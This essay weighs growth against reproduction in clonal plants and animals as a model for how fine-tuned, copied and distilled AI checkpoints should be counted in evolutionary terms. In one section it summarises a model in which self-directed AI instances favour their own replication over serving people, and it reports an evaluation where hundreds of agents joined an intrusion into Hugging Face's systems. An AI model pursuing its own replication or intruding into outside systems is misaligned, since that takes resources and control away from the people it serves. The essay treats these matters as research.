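# Growth or reproduction? Clonal organisms as a model for the continued training of an AI model

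## The question and the concepts it needs

Clonal organisms make more of themselves without sex. A strawberry sends out runners that root and become new plants, an aspen puts up new stems from its roots, and a dandelion sets seed without fertilisation. Botanists have puzzled since at least the eighteenth century over how to count such plants, and especially over whether they have had offspring or only grown. A similar question comes up in artificial intelligence, where developers usually keep changing a model after they first train it.

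Suppose a company has trained a language model and saved it to disk. Its engineers make three copies of the file. They train the first copy for several more weeks on medical journals and the second for a few hours on good customer-service replies. They leave the numbers in the third copy unchanged but attach a small trained add-on for drafting contracts. They also keep the original file. How many models are there now? Someone who counts files finds five, including the add-on. A customer who counts systems that behave differently finds four. An engineer who counts distinct full sets of numbers finds three, because the contract model is the original plus an add-on. Someone who counts models built from scratch finds one.

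### What training changes in a model

A neural network computes its output through long chains of multiplication and addition. Its *weights* are the numbers in those chains that training can adjust, and large models have billions of them. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) outlines the usual training method. A loss function measures how far the network's prediction is from the required output. At each step, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent takes a random selection of the training data and calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. One step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L, where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

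A *checkpoint* is a saved state of the weights at one point in training. The other terms describe what people do with one.

- A *copy* duplicates a checkpoint. No weight changes.
- *Further pretraining* gives an existing checkpoint more training on large amounts of general or specialised text. Normally every weight is open to change, and a long run can carry many of them a good way from where they began.
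- *Fine-tuning* is shorter training towards a task, a style or a set of behaviours. The same weights are open to change, but with fewer steps they usually move less.
- An *adapter* is a small set of added weights that engineers train while the base model's own weights stay fixed. None of the old numbers changes, though the added ones alter the result of the calculation (the short formula for this belongs with the adapter case below).

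A *branch* is a line of training that starts from a copy, while the original survives or goes on to other training. The company's medical and customer-service models are both branches.

### Genets and ramets

The botanist John Harper supplied the vocabulary for plants in 1977, and *Plant individuality* (Clarke, 2012) sets out his two main terms. A *genet* is everything that has grown from one fertilised egg, whether or not its parts are still connected. A *ramet* is one physically coherent plant or stem within a genet, produced by another ramet through ordinary vegetative growth.

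Strawberries show the difference between ramets and genets. A strawberry plant grows from a seed and sends a thin stem, called a runner, along the ground. The runner grows roots and leaves where it touches soil, forming a new plant. The runner breaks easily, and the new plant then lives independently. A bed may eventually hold six plants that came from one seed, which count as six ramets and one genet. Breaking the runners changes neither number. Mutations that build up in growing tissue don't change them either, because Clarke defines a genet by its origin and does not require its parts to be genetically uniform.

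Growth, development and reproduction are easy to tell apart in cattle. A calf grows when it gets heavier. It develops when it matures into a cow, since development is change that one individual goes through during its life. The cow reproduces when she has a calf. The distinction is less clear in the strawberry. A new ramet adds leaves and roots to the genet, as growth would, but it can also live alone and send out runners of its own, as offspring would.

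*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) explicitly distinguishes development from reproduction in AI models. It defines the organism as a whole trained model with its weights frozen for deployment. Gradient descent within a single training run is development. Fine-tuning counts as reproduction, and so does distillation, in which engineers train a new network to imitate an older one's outputs. But nothing in the arithmetic marks this boundary, since a step of pretraining and a step of fine-tuning both replace w with w − η∇L. The difference is that people stopped training in between, froze the weights and put the model to use.

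*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* describes gradient descent itself as performing cumulative selection on the weights, somewhat as a breeder steers the variation in a herd. On that reading, a kind of evolution is already happening within the training run that Dalla Riva treats as the development of one organism. Both accounts can be right if the first is about weights and the second is about whole models. But then a claim that "AI evolves" means little unless it specifies which unit is evolving.

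### Why natural selection needs a count

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, observe that AI systems replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing resources, and conclude that this creates the conditions for natural selection. The standard list of those conditions goes back to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), different variants must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and there must be inheritance. In 1970 Lewontin stated the inheritance condition in terms of fitness, so that parents that contribute more to future generations must have offspring that do so too. His 1985 wording, which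 the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, instead requires offspring to resemble their parents in the traits themselves. A collection of things that meets all the conditions is a Darwinian population.

All of them depend on already being able to tell individuals apart, because variation has to lie between individuals. If the company's medical and customer-service copies are two models, the differences between them are variation in a population. If they are two parts of one scattered model, the differences are more like those between a shaded leaf and a sunlit leaf on the same tree, and selection among models cannot act on them.

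Inheritance runs from parent to offspring, so we need to know whether there are two individuals and which is the parent. If training merely develops one model, the resemblance between its weights on Monday and on Tuesday is persistence rather than inheritance. Even when there are clearly two networks, researchers differ on whether to count them as related. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tests ways of verifying that one model derives from another, using a small benchmark of 52 pairs. It counts fine-tuned versions of a checkpoint as relatives, along with versions that had random noise added, small weights deleted or values rounded off, but it counts distilled students as unrelated. Dalla Riva would call those same students offspring. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, goes further and models inheritance through outputs alone. In that model, retraining a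 learner on its parent's outputs exactly reproduces the Wright–Fisher process, the textbook model of how chance shifts gene frequencies from one generation to the next. The weights matter to someone checking whether a file was stolen, but someone who wants to know which behaviours will spread should probably count the distilled student as well.

Differential reproduction depends on the count most directly, because it is a difference in numbers of births. Clarke points out that a botanist has to decide what to count before counting. For example, a strawberry plant in the north bed might make six runner plants and no seedlings, while one in the south bed makes two runner plants and three seedlings. A botanist who takes ramets as individuals counts both seedlings and runner plants as offspring, so the north plant has six and the south plant has five. (Such botanists usually count a seedling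 as less than one offspring because it carries only half the mother's genes, which widens the gap.) A botanist who takes genets as individuals counts the runner plants as growth, so the north plant has no offspring and the south plant has three.

Harper's field observations don't settle whether a plant is growing or reproducing. He tracks the size of a genet with the equation g(t+1) = g(t) + B − D, where g is the number of parts, B the number of new parts and D the number that have died. A botanist who treats ramets as the individuals could record the same data and call B the number of births. Harper's followers call it growth, and they use growth as a proxy for fitness because they expect a bigger plant to set more seed. This proxy fails for plants that set no seed. All the *Hydrilla verticillata* in Florida are female, so none of them can reproduce sexually, yet the weed has choked waterways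 across the state. Its fitness is zero if we count genets but very high if we count ramets. Defenders of the genet answer that a plant without sex cannot adapt quickly and will lose in the long run, but Clarke judges the comparative evidence on this to be mixed. She also cites a demonstration by Pedersen and Tuomi that the two ways of counting are mathematically non-equivalent once the models include realistic complications such as crowding, so the choice between them is not just a choice of words.

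The choice of unit also determines how generations are counted. Clarke (2010), in *The Problem of Biological Individuality*, gives the example of a biologist who samples genes every few decades. The samples may miss an evolutionary change altogether in a tree that lives for centuries, and will skip over many fluctuations in a short-lived insect. AI models raise the same difficulty. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, measure the speed of evolution by the number of generations a population needs to recover most of the growth it lost when its environment changed. A year of work at one company may contain thousands of generations if every saved checkpoint starts one, but perhaps two if only a public release does.

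Some biologists would stop counting individuals. Leigh Van Valen proposed measuring the expansion of living mass instead, and Frédéric Bouchard has argued that selection needs only things that persist for different lengths of time, not reproduction. Against the persistence view, Clarke argues that anyone who measures time to extinction still needs some idea of how often to look. That seems right, but it is a weaker dependence on individuals than the one she started from. In their paper on coexistence, Lo and Zhao make a proposal for AI that is similar to the biologists'. They define the individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A large deployed model then comprises many individuals, and population size measures computing power rather than the number of models. If the company gives its medical model ten times the hardware of its contract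 model, the medical model has ten times the population. Adding servers that run the identical file would increase the population without changing any weights.

That choice affects what their theory predicts. Lo and Zhao use a model in which every individual chooses between two actions and a shared environment determines which one succeeds. Suppose one action doubles an individual's line in good years and halves it in bad years, the other does the reverse, and good and bad years are equally likely. If a thousand instances each toss their own coin, about half of them double and half of them halve every year, and the population grows by a factor of ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25. If all thousand follow a single toss each year, the whole population either doubles or halves. The expected logarithm of growth is then ½ log 2 + ½ log ½ = 0, so its long-run growth rate is zero. The hardware, the weights and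 the policy are the same in both cases, and only the unit that makes the choice differs. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that independent choice is a natural assumption for separately deployed copies but only an approximation when several of their instances act together as one large model.

### What reproduction requires

A definition of reproduction that covers cattle, runners and checkpoints has to be fairly abstract. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, begins with one he calls shallow but reasonable. He defines reproduction as the production of a new individual, caused mainly by particular existing individuals, where parent and offspring are of the same kind in a broad sense. This distinguishes reproduction from growth, in which the same individual continues. It also excludes things that appear without definite parents, as well as waste and artefacts, which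 an organism produces but which are not of its kind.

A checkpoint's dependence on outside machinery does not rule it out as a reproducer. Engineers copy it and machines carry out the training, but a virus also multiplies only by getting a cell to do the work. In his later textbook chapter *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith calls things that multiply this way scaffolded reproducers, and he is willing to ask whether artefacts and ideas, as well as genes and organisms, vary, pass on traits and differ in reproductive success.

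James Griesemer has proposed stricter requirements: offspring must consist partly of material from the parent, and they must develop before they can reproduce. Godfrey-Smith rejects both as too narrow. An infected cell builds a new retrovirus from the cell's own materials, so the parent virus passes on its structure but no matter. Retroviruses still evolve. If he is right, distillation is not ruled out as reproduction just because no weights pass from teacher to student.

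He is equally unconcerned about whether making runners counts as reproduction. If a strawberry produces ramets that vary, differ in how many further ramets they make, and pass on their differences, then the ingredients for Darwinian change are present. Calling the process "reproduction-like" instead doesn't affect the evolution. This shifts the argument from the word to the features of the process, and we can ask four questions about those features for each plant and each kind of training.

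1. Is there a new countable thing? Godfrey-Smith treats reproduction as a matter of particular things and leaves their types aside. Two bacteria with the same genes are two bacteria, so identical weights do not by themselves rule out a second model. Daniel Janzen's view that all the dandelions of one clone are a single scattered plant conflicts with this, and the dandelion case takes it up.

2. Does it differ heritably? A bacterium that divides without mutating has still reproduced, so a "no" here does not turn reproduction into growth. It does mean that selection has no difference to act on. For a model, the thing to find out is whether a change made in training carries over into whatever people later build from it.

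3. Can it succeed or fail separately? Selection, as Clarke describes it, requires objects separate enough for one to be deleted or copied while another is not. A strawberry ramet with its own roots can outlive its parent, whereas a leaf cannot. Separateness comes in degrees, and copies of a model may have less of it than their separate files suggest. Lo and Zhao build their theory around the fact that instances of one model family share weights and infrastructure, so that a single fault can bring many of them down together.

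4. Does the parent continue? A strawberry plant survives its runners. A dividing bacterium leaves two cells, neither of them obviously the old one, and Godfrey-Smith still counts this as reproduction. A caterpillar also disappears, but leaves exactly one butterfly. The useful thing to ask when a parent is gone is therefore how many have taken its place. Where each individual can have at most one successor, there is replacement without multiplication, and, as *Individuals* points out, fitness can then differ only if the population keeps shrinking. The company in the example kept its original file. Had it overwritten that file with the medical version and made no other copies, it would have had one model before the training and one after.

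## The dandelion clone: one scattered individual or many plants

In a short 1977 paper, *What Are Dandelions and Aphids?*, the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions of one clone are a single individual. On this view, a new seedling is only the latest part of that individual, even though it seems to be a separate one. It has its own taproot, leaves and flowers, and it goes on living if the parent dies.

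### Janzen's argument

Janzen assumes that nearly all dandelion seed comes from apomixis, the production of seed without fertilisation, so it is genetically identical to the plant that bore it. Janzen also assumes that outcrossing, in which pollen from one plant fertilises another, is very rare. If both assumptions are true, one fertilised egg can lead to many thousands of plants over decades without a second fertilisation in the line.

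Evolutionary biologists need a concept of the individual to say what has reproductive fitness. Suppose two plants of the same clone grow side by side, and one sets twice as much seed because it landed in better soil. Next year's seedlings carry the same genes whichever plant they came from, so the difference between the two plants has no evolutionary effect. The mix of genes in the meadow changes only when one clone becomes more common relative to another. Janzen assigns fitness to the whole clone, which he calls the *evolutionary individual*.

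Janzen compares the dandelion clone, which he treats as a single plant in many separate pieces, with a tree. A tree also consists of repeated units. Its twigs put out leaves, flower and die while others replace them, and nobody counts a new twig as a birth. In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Janzen calls the clone "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots". Its parts move about as seeds, grow as young plants, divide when they flower, and die. He says selection could have produced an organism with all these parts in contact, but the scattered arrangement suits the resource that dandelions live on.

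Godfrey-Smith shows that one can also reach this view by small steps. An oak is one individual with many branches. A violet spreads by runners, which are flimsier than a trunk and lie along the ground, but the new parts still arise by ordinary growth. It seems arbitrary to let the thickness of the connection decide how many individuals there are, so André Ariew and Richard Lewontin conclude that if a tree is one individual, so are all the ramets of a violet taken together. Dandelions are a harder case because each new plant begins as a seed, but Janzen still counts the clone as one individual. He regards an apomictic seed as a way for the clone to move a piece of itself.

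Janzen gives the example of groundhogs, whose digging exposes bare soil where dandelion seedlings can establish themselves. Suppose groundhogs become common in a meadow, and a survey a few years later finds five times as many dandelions. Someone counting plants would report a population explosion, but in Janzen's view the same individual has grown larger, as a tree does when a forester fells its neighbours. The difference matters because births normally add competitors and variation for selection to act on, and if Janzen's assumptions hold, the new dandelions add neither.

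Janzen's other case was aphids, small insects that feed on plant sap. In many species, a female hatches from a fertilised egg in spring and gives birth, without mating, to daughters that do the same throughout the summer. In autumn, a sexual generation mates and lays eggs. Janzen counts all the summer aphids from one egg as a single individual that feeds in many places at once. Loxdale (2008), in *Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a 'super-organism'*, cites a calculation that one female could have 7.6 × 10²⁸ descendants in a season under ideal conditions, assuming 50 offspring per mother and 18 generations. By Janzen's definition, these aphids would all be part of one individual, which would cover the Earth to a depth of about 150 kilometres.

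Some aphid specialists think of a clone this way. *The masters of cloning*, on the reference site Aphids on the World's Plants, describes a clone as a "super-individual" whose members are expendable as long as the clone survives. It adds that a clone spread over a large area is hard to kill, because whatever kills aphids at one time and place reaches only some of it. This advantage depends on the dangers being local.

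### Copies of an unchanged checkpoint

The closest AI equivalent to this is a set of copies of one unchanged checkpoint, which fits Janzen's assumptions better than dandelions do. Copying a file preserves every weight exactly, and an engineer can check this by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. The copies also have no equivalent of the occasional outcrossed seed. If a company runs one thousand copies on Monday and ten thousand on Friday, on Janzen's view one individual has grown tenfold without reproducing.

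Such numbers are realistic. Lo and Zhao's paper on coexistence cites OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question in mathematics. If all of them used the same weights, Janzen would count them as one individual that was briefly very large. Robert Cook, who counted clonal plants the same way, held that a clone dies when its last stem does. Similarly, the AI individual would outlast the agents' work and die when someone deleted the last copy of the checkpoint.

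Copies with identical weights behave differently because they receive different instructions and because many systems choose each word partly at random. Similarly, dandelions of one clone look different in sun and in shade, and on Janzen's assumptions their seeds don't carry the difference. A new copy started from the checkpoint has the same weights as before, whatever earlier copies did. Unless someone trains on the outputs, the copies have no heritable differences for selection to act on.

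This limits how much one can learn from a large number of copies. A laboratory that gives the same test to ten thousand copies has thoroughly measured one set of weights. It learns how that model's behaviour varies with chance and circumstance but little about how models differ, just as a botanist who studies the leaves of one oak learns little about how oaks differ. Someone who treats the copies as ten thousand independent members of a population will be far too confident about the next model.

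### The same number as size or as population

Lo and Zhao instead treat units of computing power as individuals. Individuals that share a heritable policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year. An individual's offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle. If a lineage has 1,000 instances in this cycle and 1,200 in the next, each instance has had 1.2 offspring on average.

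Janzen could accept all these measurements, at least for unchanged copies, and describe them as one body that has grown by a fifth. He would call Lo and Zhao's population size the size of the individual. Their growth equation multiplies the number of instances by some factor in each generation, and the result is the same whichever name is used.

The names matter when we ask how successful a model has been. A checkpoint that millions of people use but nobody ever trains further is very prolific by Lo and Zhao's measure. By Janzen's, it is one huge individual with no offspring, like a clone that covers a hillside but has never set a fertilised seed. An obscure checkpoint from which researchers have built fifty new models has little bulk but perhaps many offspring, if Dalla Riva is right to count fine-tuning as reproduction. Counting computing power helps to predict which lineage will fill the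 next data centre, but counting descendants is probably a better way to predict which weights later models will start from.

Pepper and Herron (2008) argue in *Does Biology Need an Organism Concept?* that, as a rule of thumb, a new definition of the organism may change the questions biologists ask about a single species but won't change the answers. The definition may affect the result when biologists compare species. Anyone correlating lifespan with some feature of the environment, for example, has to decide whether to enter the age of a coral polyp or of the whole colony. Clarke's two strawberry plants, which swap ranks when a botanist changes the unit, suggest that the definition can affect answers even within a single species, although Pepper and Herron could reply that the botanist has then asked a different question. Their warning about comparisons also applies to AI. One run of an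 assistant may last for minutes while its checkpoint stays in service for a year, so a table of "model lifespans" that mixed the two would be useless.

### When all the instances act together

In Lo and Zhao's main model, the instances of a lineage choose their actions independently. Appendix D of their paper covers the opposite extreme, where every instance of a lineage takes the same action in each generation. This looks closer to Janzen's view of a clone as one individual, since a thousand instances now all act the same way.

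The choice in their model is between two kinds of behaviour. An *aligned* instance provides a service to people at some cost to its own replication, while a *self-directed* instance puts everything into replicating. Unless people reward the service well, self-directed instances do better in a normal generation. Occasionally a failure of shared weights or infrastructure hits the whole lineage, and people may then prefer to restore the instances that have been useful to them. Let p be the probability of such a failure and f the probability that an instance acts in the aligned way. Write a₁ and b₁ for the average offspring of an aligned and a self-directed instance after a failure, and a₂ and b₂ for the same quantities in a normal generation. With independent choices, the long-run growth rate of the lineage is

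p log(f a₁ + (1 − f) b₁) + (1 − p) log(f a₂ + (1 − f) b₂).

With joint action it becomes

f [p log a₁ + (1 − p) log a₂] + (1 − f) [p log b₁ + (1 − p) log b₂].

As in the earlier coin-toss example, joint action removes the protection that a mixture gives. The growth rate is then linear in f, so it is highest when either every instance is aligned or none is, unless the two actions tie.

The best aligned share can depend heavily on whether instances choose independently or act jointly. Suppose failures occur in 5 per cent of generations, the aligned service takes a tenth of an instance's resources, and people restore every aligned instance and no others, giving no rewards in normal times. Lo and Zhao find that if a lineage cannot repair itself, selection on independent instances favours an aligned share of 50 per cent. If the lineage can repair itself a tenth as well as people can, their formulas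 give a best share of about 40 per cent with independent choices and 100 per cent with joint action. If it can repair itself three tenths as well, the best share is about 20 per cent with independent choices and zero with joint action.

So acting together can raise or lower the aligned share. Lo and Zhao stress that it makes alignment harder to sustain, because the lineage abandons alignment at a lower level of self-repair. In this example, that level falls from about 0.53 of what people can do to about 0.16.

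In Appendix D, a lineage still has as many individuals as it has units of computing power, but only one chooser. Janzen counts a dandelion clone as a single individual, although its plants, which share the same genes, don't have to act together. Their seeds land in different places and meet different fates, which makes the clone safer. In that respect, the clone resembles a lineage in Lo and Zhao's main model more than one in the appendix.

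Actual systems probably fall between the two extremes. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were not acting as a single individual, since hundreds did not take part, but it is hard to believe that 700 of them chose the same target independently.

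### Does a new individual need new genes?

Godfrey-Smith asks what general principle could make all those dandelions one thing. The obvious candidate is that reproduction requires a new individual, and that a new individual must differ genetically from its parents. He applies this principle to a dish of bacteria. A bacterium that divided without mutating would not have reproduced, and the dish would merely be growing. Viruses would reproduce only when they mutated or recombined. Yet bacteria and viruses evolve, so the kind of reproduction that evolution depends on cannot require genetic novelty.

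If a resistant strain takes over the dish from a susceptible one, a follower of Janzen can describe the strains as two large individuals, one of which grew faster. But differential growth then has the role that biologists normally assign to differential reproduction, and the distinction Janzen wanted loses much of its point. The principle also makes the number of individuals depend on tiny changes, since a million cell divisions would add no new individual until one cell mutated.

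Identical twins raise the same difficulty, because they come from one fertilised egg and so would be two parts of one scattered person. Loxdale (2003), in *Rapid changes in clonal lines*, mentions a more extreme case: parasitic wasps that can produce thousands of offspring from a single fertilised egg.

These examples rely on the distinction between a type and its tokens. A type is a kind or pattern, and its tokens are the particular things that fit it. Ten printed copies of *Emma* are ten tokens of one type, so either "one" or "ten" can be a proper answer to "How many books are there?" Godfrey-Smith points out that Janzen is calling his dandelions parts of one particular thing, not merely tokens of one genetic type. They could be tokens of one type and still be offspring. Having the same genes doesn't establish that they are parts of one thing, just as having the same text doesn't make ten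 copies of *Emma* one large book.

The name of an AI model normally refers to a type, which is a particular set of weight values. The files and running copies are tokens of that type, so a company can truthfully say that it has one model and ten thousand running copies. If the copies are unchanged, Godfrey-Smith and Janzen would disagree about how many individuals there are but agree that there are no differences between the copies for selection to act on.

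Gorelick (2012), in *Mitosis circumscribes individuals; sex creates new individuals*, defends Janzen's count on other grounds. He treats sex as the boundary between individuals, and by sex he means meiosis (the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes) and the fusion of nuclei at fertilisation. He argues that, around these events, an organism also resets most of the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Everything that grows by ordinary cell division from one reset to the next is one individual, however far apart the pieces are. The twins count as two individuals under this rule, because the reset after fertilisation finishes only after the embryo has split, and each twin completes its own. The dandelion clone counts as one. Less plausibly, so do all the Cabernet Franc cuttings in the world, and Dolly the cloned sheep was the same individual as her genetic mother.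 Gorelick also admits that he has no idea what an individual is in bacteria or viruses, which have no meiosis, though he grants that ordinary population genetics works well enough for them. His rule gives no answer for checkpoints either.

A rival criterion contradicts Janzen by counting a new individual wherever the life cycle passes through a single cell, which biologists call a unicellular bottleneck. An apomictic dandelion seed develops from one unfertilised egg cell, so every seedling is a new individual, whereas a strawberry runner grows from a tip with many cells and is only growth. The criterion is appealing because a body that starts as one cell starts genetically uniform, and any mutation in that cell reaches every part of the body. Gorelick objects that many life cycles have no clean single-celled stage. In *Gnetum gnemon*, a relative of the conifers, the egg nucleus shares its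 cell with thousands of other nuclei. This is a problem for a general rule but does little to support Janzen's view of dandelions. The nearest equivalent for a model is the saved file from which a new deployment starts, since an edit to that file reaches every instance. By that analogy, a separate deployment could count as a new individual even if no weight had changed.

### Clones that vary

Janzen's count also rests on the factual claim that the members of a clone are identical. Loxdale argues that evidence from genetic markers has refuted this claim for aphids. He remarks that a perfect clone would be a strange population, with a mean for every trait and no variance. Copies of a checkpoint are such a population, as far as their weights go. In grape phylloxera, a close relative of aphids, one laboratory study followed eight asexual lineages for 15 generations and found altered markers in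 123 of 156 insects. This is good evidence that members of a clone differ, but weaker evidence that they pass the differences on, because the alterations were scattered at random and did not build up along particular lineages. Loxdale also notes that most of the mutations found within aphid clones are in body cells, with only some in the cells that give rise to offspring.

Resistance to pesticides bears more directly on inheritance. The spotted alfalfa aphid reached the United States in the early 1950s, probably as one or a few asexual founders. One large valley in California produced an estimated 1.7 × 10¹¹ aphids over two growing seasons. Loxdale estimates that, at one mutation per gene in every ten million births, this could yield about 17,000 mutations. Resistance to organophosphate insecticides soon appeared. If there was only one founder, the resistance must have arisen inside what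 Janzen would call one individual, but if there were several, one of them might already have carried it. A study of the greenbug, a cereal pest, is less open to that doubt because it found variation within clones that was related to pesticide selection over several generations.

Some of Loxdale's other evidence does not contradict Janzen. Highly resistant forms of the peach-potato aphid increase while farmers spray and decline over winter, partly because they are sluggish and respond poorly to alarm signals. If the resistant and susceptible aphids belong to different clones, this is competition between evolutionary individuals, which Janzen's view allows.

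Gorelick accepts that aphid clones vary but denies that this counts against Janzen. He says that ordinary cell division always produces differences, and that a nerve cell differs more from a liver cell in the same body than offspring do from their parents. Pepper and Herron likewise note that an adult mammal counts as one genetic organism only if we ignore its mutations. But Gorelick must then treat a purely apomictic lineage as a population of one. He predicts that such lineages will evolve mainly by chance and mutation, with selection mattering less than it does in sexual populations, and he offers this prediction as a test of his definition. The quick rise of resistance under spraying looks much more like selection. He could call it selection within an individual, like the selection that shapes our immune cells. He could then still count the clone as one individual, but explaining the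 resistance would require counting separate aphids.

Checkpoint copies escape Loxdale's objection only as long as nobody changes them. The two neighboring dandelions were interchangeable because they carried the same genes. If a company trains one copy of its checkpoint on medical journals and leaves another as it was, every copy made from the medical version carries the changed weights. If hospitals then order many of these copies, the mix of weights in use shifts. Janzen's argument that identical parts form a single unit of fitness no longer applies, because the copies now differ.

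To extend Janzen's view to this case, one would have to choose whether common origin or identity makes an individual. If common origin does, the medical model is still part of the original, as is everything else anyone ever trains from it, however different it becomes. If identity does, a single training step ends the old individual, and a long run produces thousands in succession. Janzen never had to choose, because he assumed that common origin and identity go together in dandelions.

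## The aspen grove: connected stems that slowly diverge

A quaking aspen starts from a seed, spreads its roots sideways and puts up new stems from them, each of which looks like a separate tree. The most famous clone, Pando, grows in Fishlake National Forest in Utah. It covers 42.6 hectares and has about 47,000 stems. A stem lives for 110 years on average, but the roots replace stems that die, so the clone can be far older than any stem in it. In Harper's terms, Pando is one genet and each stem is a ramet. The stems all go back to one seed, but they no longer carry exactly the same genes.

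Cells make occasional mistakes when they copy their DNA, and Godfrey-Smith estimates how fast these add up in a human body. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per DNA letter per cell division, a human cell with about 6 × 10⁹ letters gains about 1.8 single-letter changes, or point mutations, each time it divides. Two cells whose common ancestor lies 40 divisions back are separated by 80 divisions in total, so they differ by about 144 point mutations. Most of these fall in stretches of DNA that don't code for proteins, and Godfrey-Smith admits that his numbers are artificially precise. But some repetitive stretches mutate much faster, with perhaps 50 changes per division across the genome, and he concludes that almost no two cells in a person are genetically identical.

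*Somatic mutations* are changes that arise in body cells during growth, and an organism whose parts differ because of them is a *mosaic*. An animal's somatic mutations normally die with it, because its eggs or sperm come from a line of cells that separates from the rest early in life. Plants have no such early separation. According to Clarke, they keep undifferentiated tissue among their other tissues, and it can produce both flowers and new stems. A mutation in this tissue can therefore reach a seed or a whole new tree. *A genome assembly and the somatic genetic and epigenetic mutation rate* describes a wild poplar in Oregon whose two main stems have been growing apart for about 330 years. In Pando, some stems may have been growing apart for thousands of years.

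### Looking for mutations in Pando

Pineau, Mock and colleagues (2024) set out to trace these mutations across the grove in *Mosaic of Somatic Mutations in Earth's Oldest Living Organism, Pando*. The revised version, *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando*, uses leaves picked on a 50-metre grid over Pando and its surroundings. Of these 184 samples, 89 belonged to the clone. The team also took 101 samples of leaves, roots and bark from two small areas inside it, at distances of 1 to 15 metres. To cover so many samples, they read only selected fragments of each genome, on average about 14 times per fragment in the grid samples and 18 times in those from the two small areas.

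The seed that founded Pando is long gone, so nobody can compare a stem with the original genome. Instead, the team looked for somatic mutations by elimination. They removed any variant that also appeared in neighbouring clones or in 100 aspens from elsewhere in the region, since it was probably older than Pando. They also removed variants present in more than 80 per cent of the Pando samples, for much the same reason, and variants in only one sample, because these could be reading errors. That left 3,942 candidate mutations in the 89 grid samples.

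A new stem grows from a nearby root, so neighbours should share more mutations than distant stems do. In the grid samples they barely did, with a correlation of −0.02 between distance and the proportion of shared mutations. One of the study's reviewers doubts that this differs from chance. Samples with the same mutation were 264 metres apart on average, compared with 280 metres when the team randomly shuffled the locations. In the close-up samples, the correlation was clearer for leaves (−0.44) but weak for roots (−0.11).

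One explanation the team offers is that Pando is well mixed. An aspen root can extend up to 15 metres in one generation of stems, and the grove is about two kilometres across at its widest, so a line of stems could cross it in about 133 generations. If each generation took the average stem lifetime of 110 years, the crossing would take nearly 15,000 years, longer than the lowest estimate of Pando's age. But stems can sprout long before their parents die, so the crossing could be much faster.

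The other explanation is that most mutations stay in the tissue where they arose and never reach the cells that make new stems. An earlier study of the woodland strawberry gives this some support, since it found mutations in mother plants that were missing from the daughters on their runners. Pando's leaves also had more mutations than its roots or branches, and the mutations in a leaf are lost when it falls.

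Many of the mutations may also not be real. When the team sequenced twelve samples eight more times, they found that the first pass had picked up only about a fifth of the mutations that the repeats revealed. They conclude that either they are missing about 80 per cent of the true mutations or only 20 per cent of the ones they detected are true. One reviewer suspects false positives, partly because the reconstructed family tree is shaped like a star, with nearly all the samples branching off near the centre. But *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, an earlier study of 719 stems from 20 aspen clones, also found a star-like pattern after confirming each mutation with two repeat tests. Purely random errors also would not explain why neighbouring leaves in Pando resemble each other. So some of the mosaic is probably real, but it is hard to say how much. In their assessment of *Mosaic of somatic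 mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando*, the editors call the study useful but its evidence on age and distance incomplete.

The age estimate depends on the same uncertain count. From the grid samples, the team gets about 34,000 years if every detected mutation is real and none were missed, 36,000 if they missed four fifths, and 17,000 if only a fifth are real. The close-up samples widen the range to 12,000 to 37,000 years. An earlier range, in Live Science's *Pando, the world's largest organism, may have been growing nonstop*, was 16,000 to 80,000 years. All these figures use a mutation rate from another tree species, and if Pando's own rate were twice as high, the ages would halve. Pollen in a nearby lake bed shows that poplars have grown in the area continuously for 15,000 years, but not that they were this clone.

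### How a mutation takes over a new shoot

The evidence is better for eelgrass, a flowering plant that grows on the seabed and spreads by creeping stems. *Somatic genetic drift and multilevel selection in a clonal seagrass* (2020) reports thousands of single-letter DNA differences among the shoots of one large clone. The researchers sequenced 24 shoots from a site in Finland and read each genome about 80 times, which makes errors much easier to spot than in the Pando data. *The evolving clone*, an account by one of the researchers, adds that hundreds of genes had protein-altering changes.

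A mutation that starts in one cell can come to distinguish one whole shoot from another because each new shoot grows from only a few cells (Yu, Renton and colleagues, 2024, *A somatic genetic clock for clonal species*). The growing tip of an eelgrass shoot has roughly 7 to 12 stem cells in its outer layer, and three or four of them start a new shoot. Suppose one of ten stem cells in a tip picks up a mutation. If three of the ten start the next shoot, the mutant has a 30 per cent chance of being among them. If it is, the mutation goes from a tenth of the stem cells to a third of the founding cells. After several rounds of branching, chance will usually have either eliminated the mutation or put it in every stem cell. Yu, Renton and colleagues call this *somatic genetic drift*.

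Once every cell carries a mutation on one of its two chromosome copies, about half the DNA readings show it. More than 7,000 mutations in the Finnish data were at that frequency. In the simulations by Yu and colleagues, fixed mutations soon begin to build up at a steady rate that hardly depends on how often the plant branches, because faster branching fixes mutations more often but fewer at a time. The researchers could therefore use fixed mutations as a clock, which they calibrated with cultivated clones aged 4 and 17 years. A line of shoots gains about one fixed mutation every two years. Most of the 15 wild clones were estimated to be less than 40 years old, but one in Finland was estimated at 1,403 years. That is about eighty times the age of the oldest calibration plants, so the estimate deserves some caution. An Estonian clone whose three sampled shoots spanned only 20 metres was estimated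 at 352 years, so size can be a very poor guide to age.

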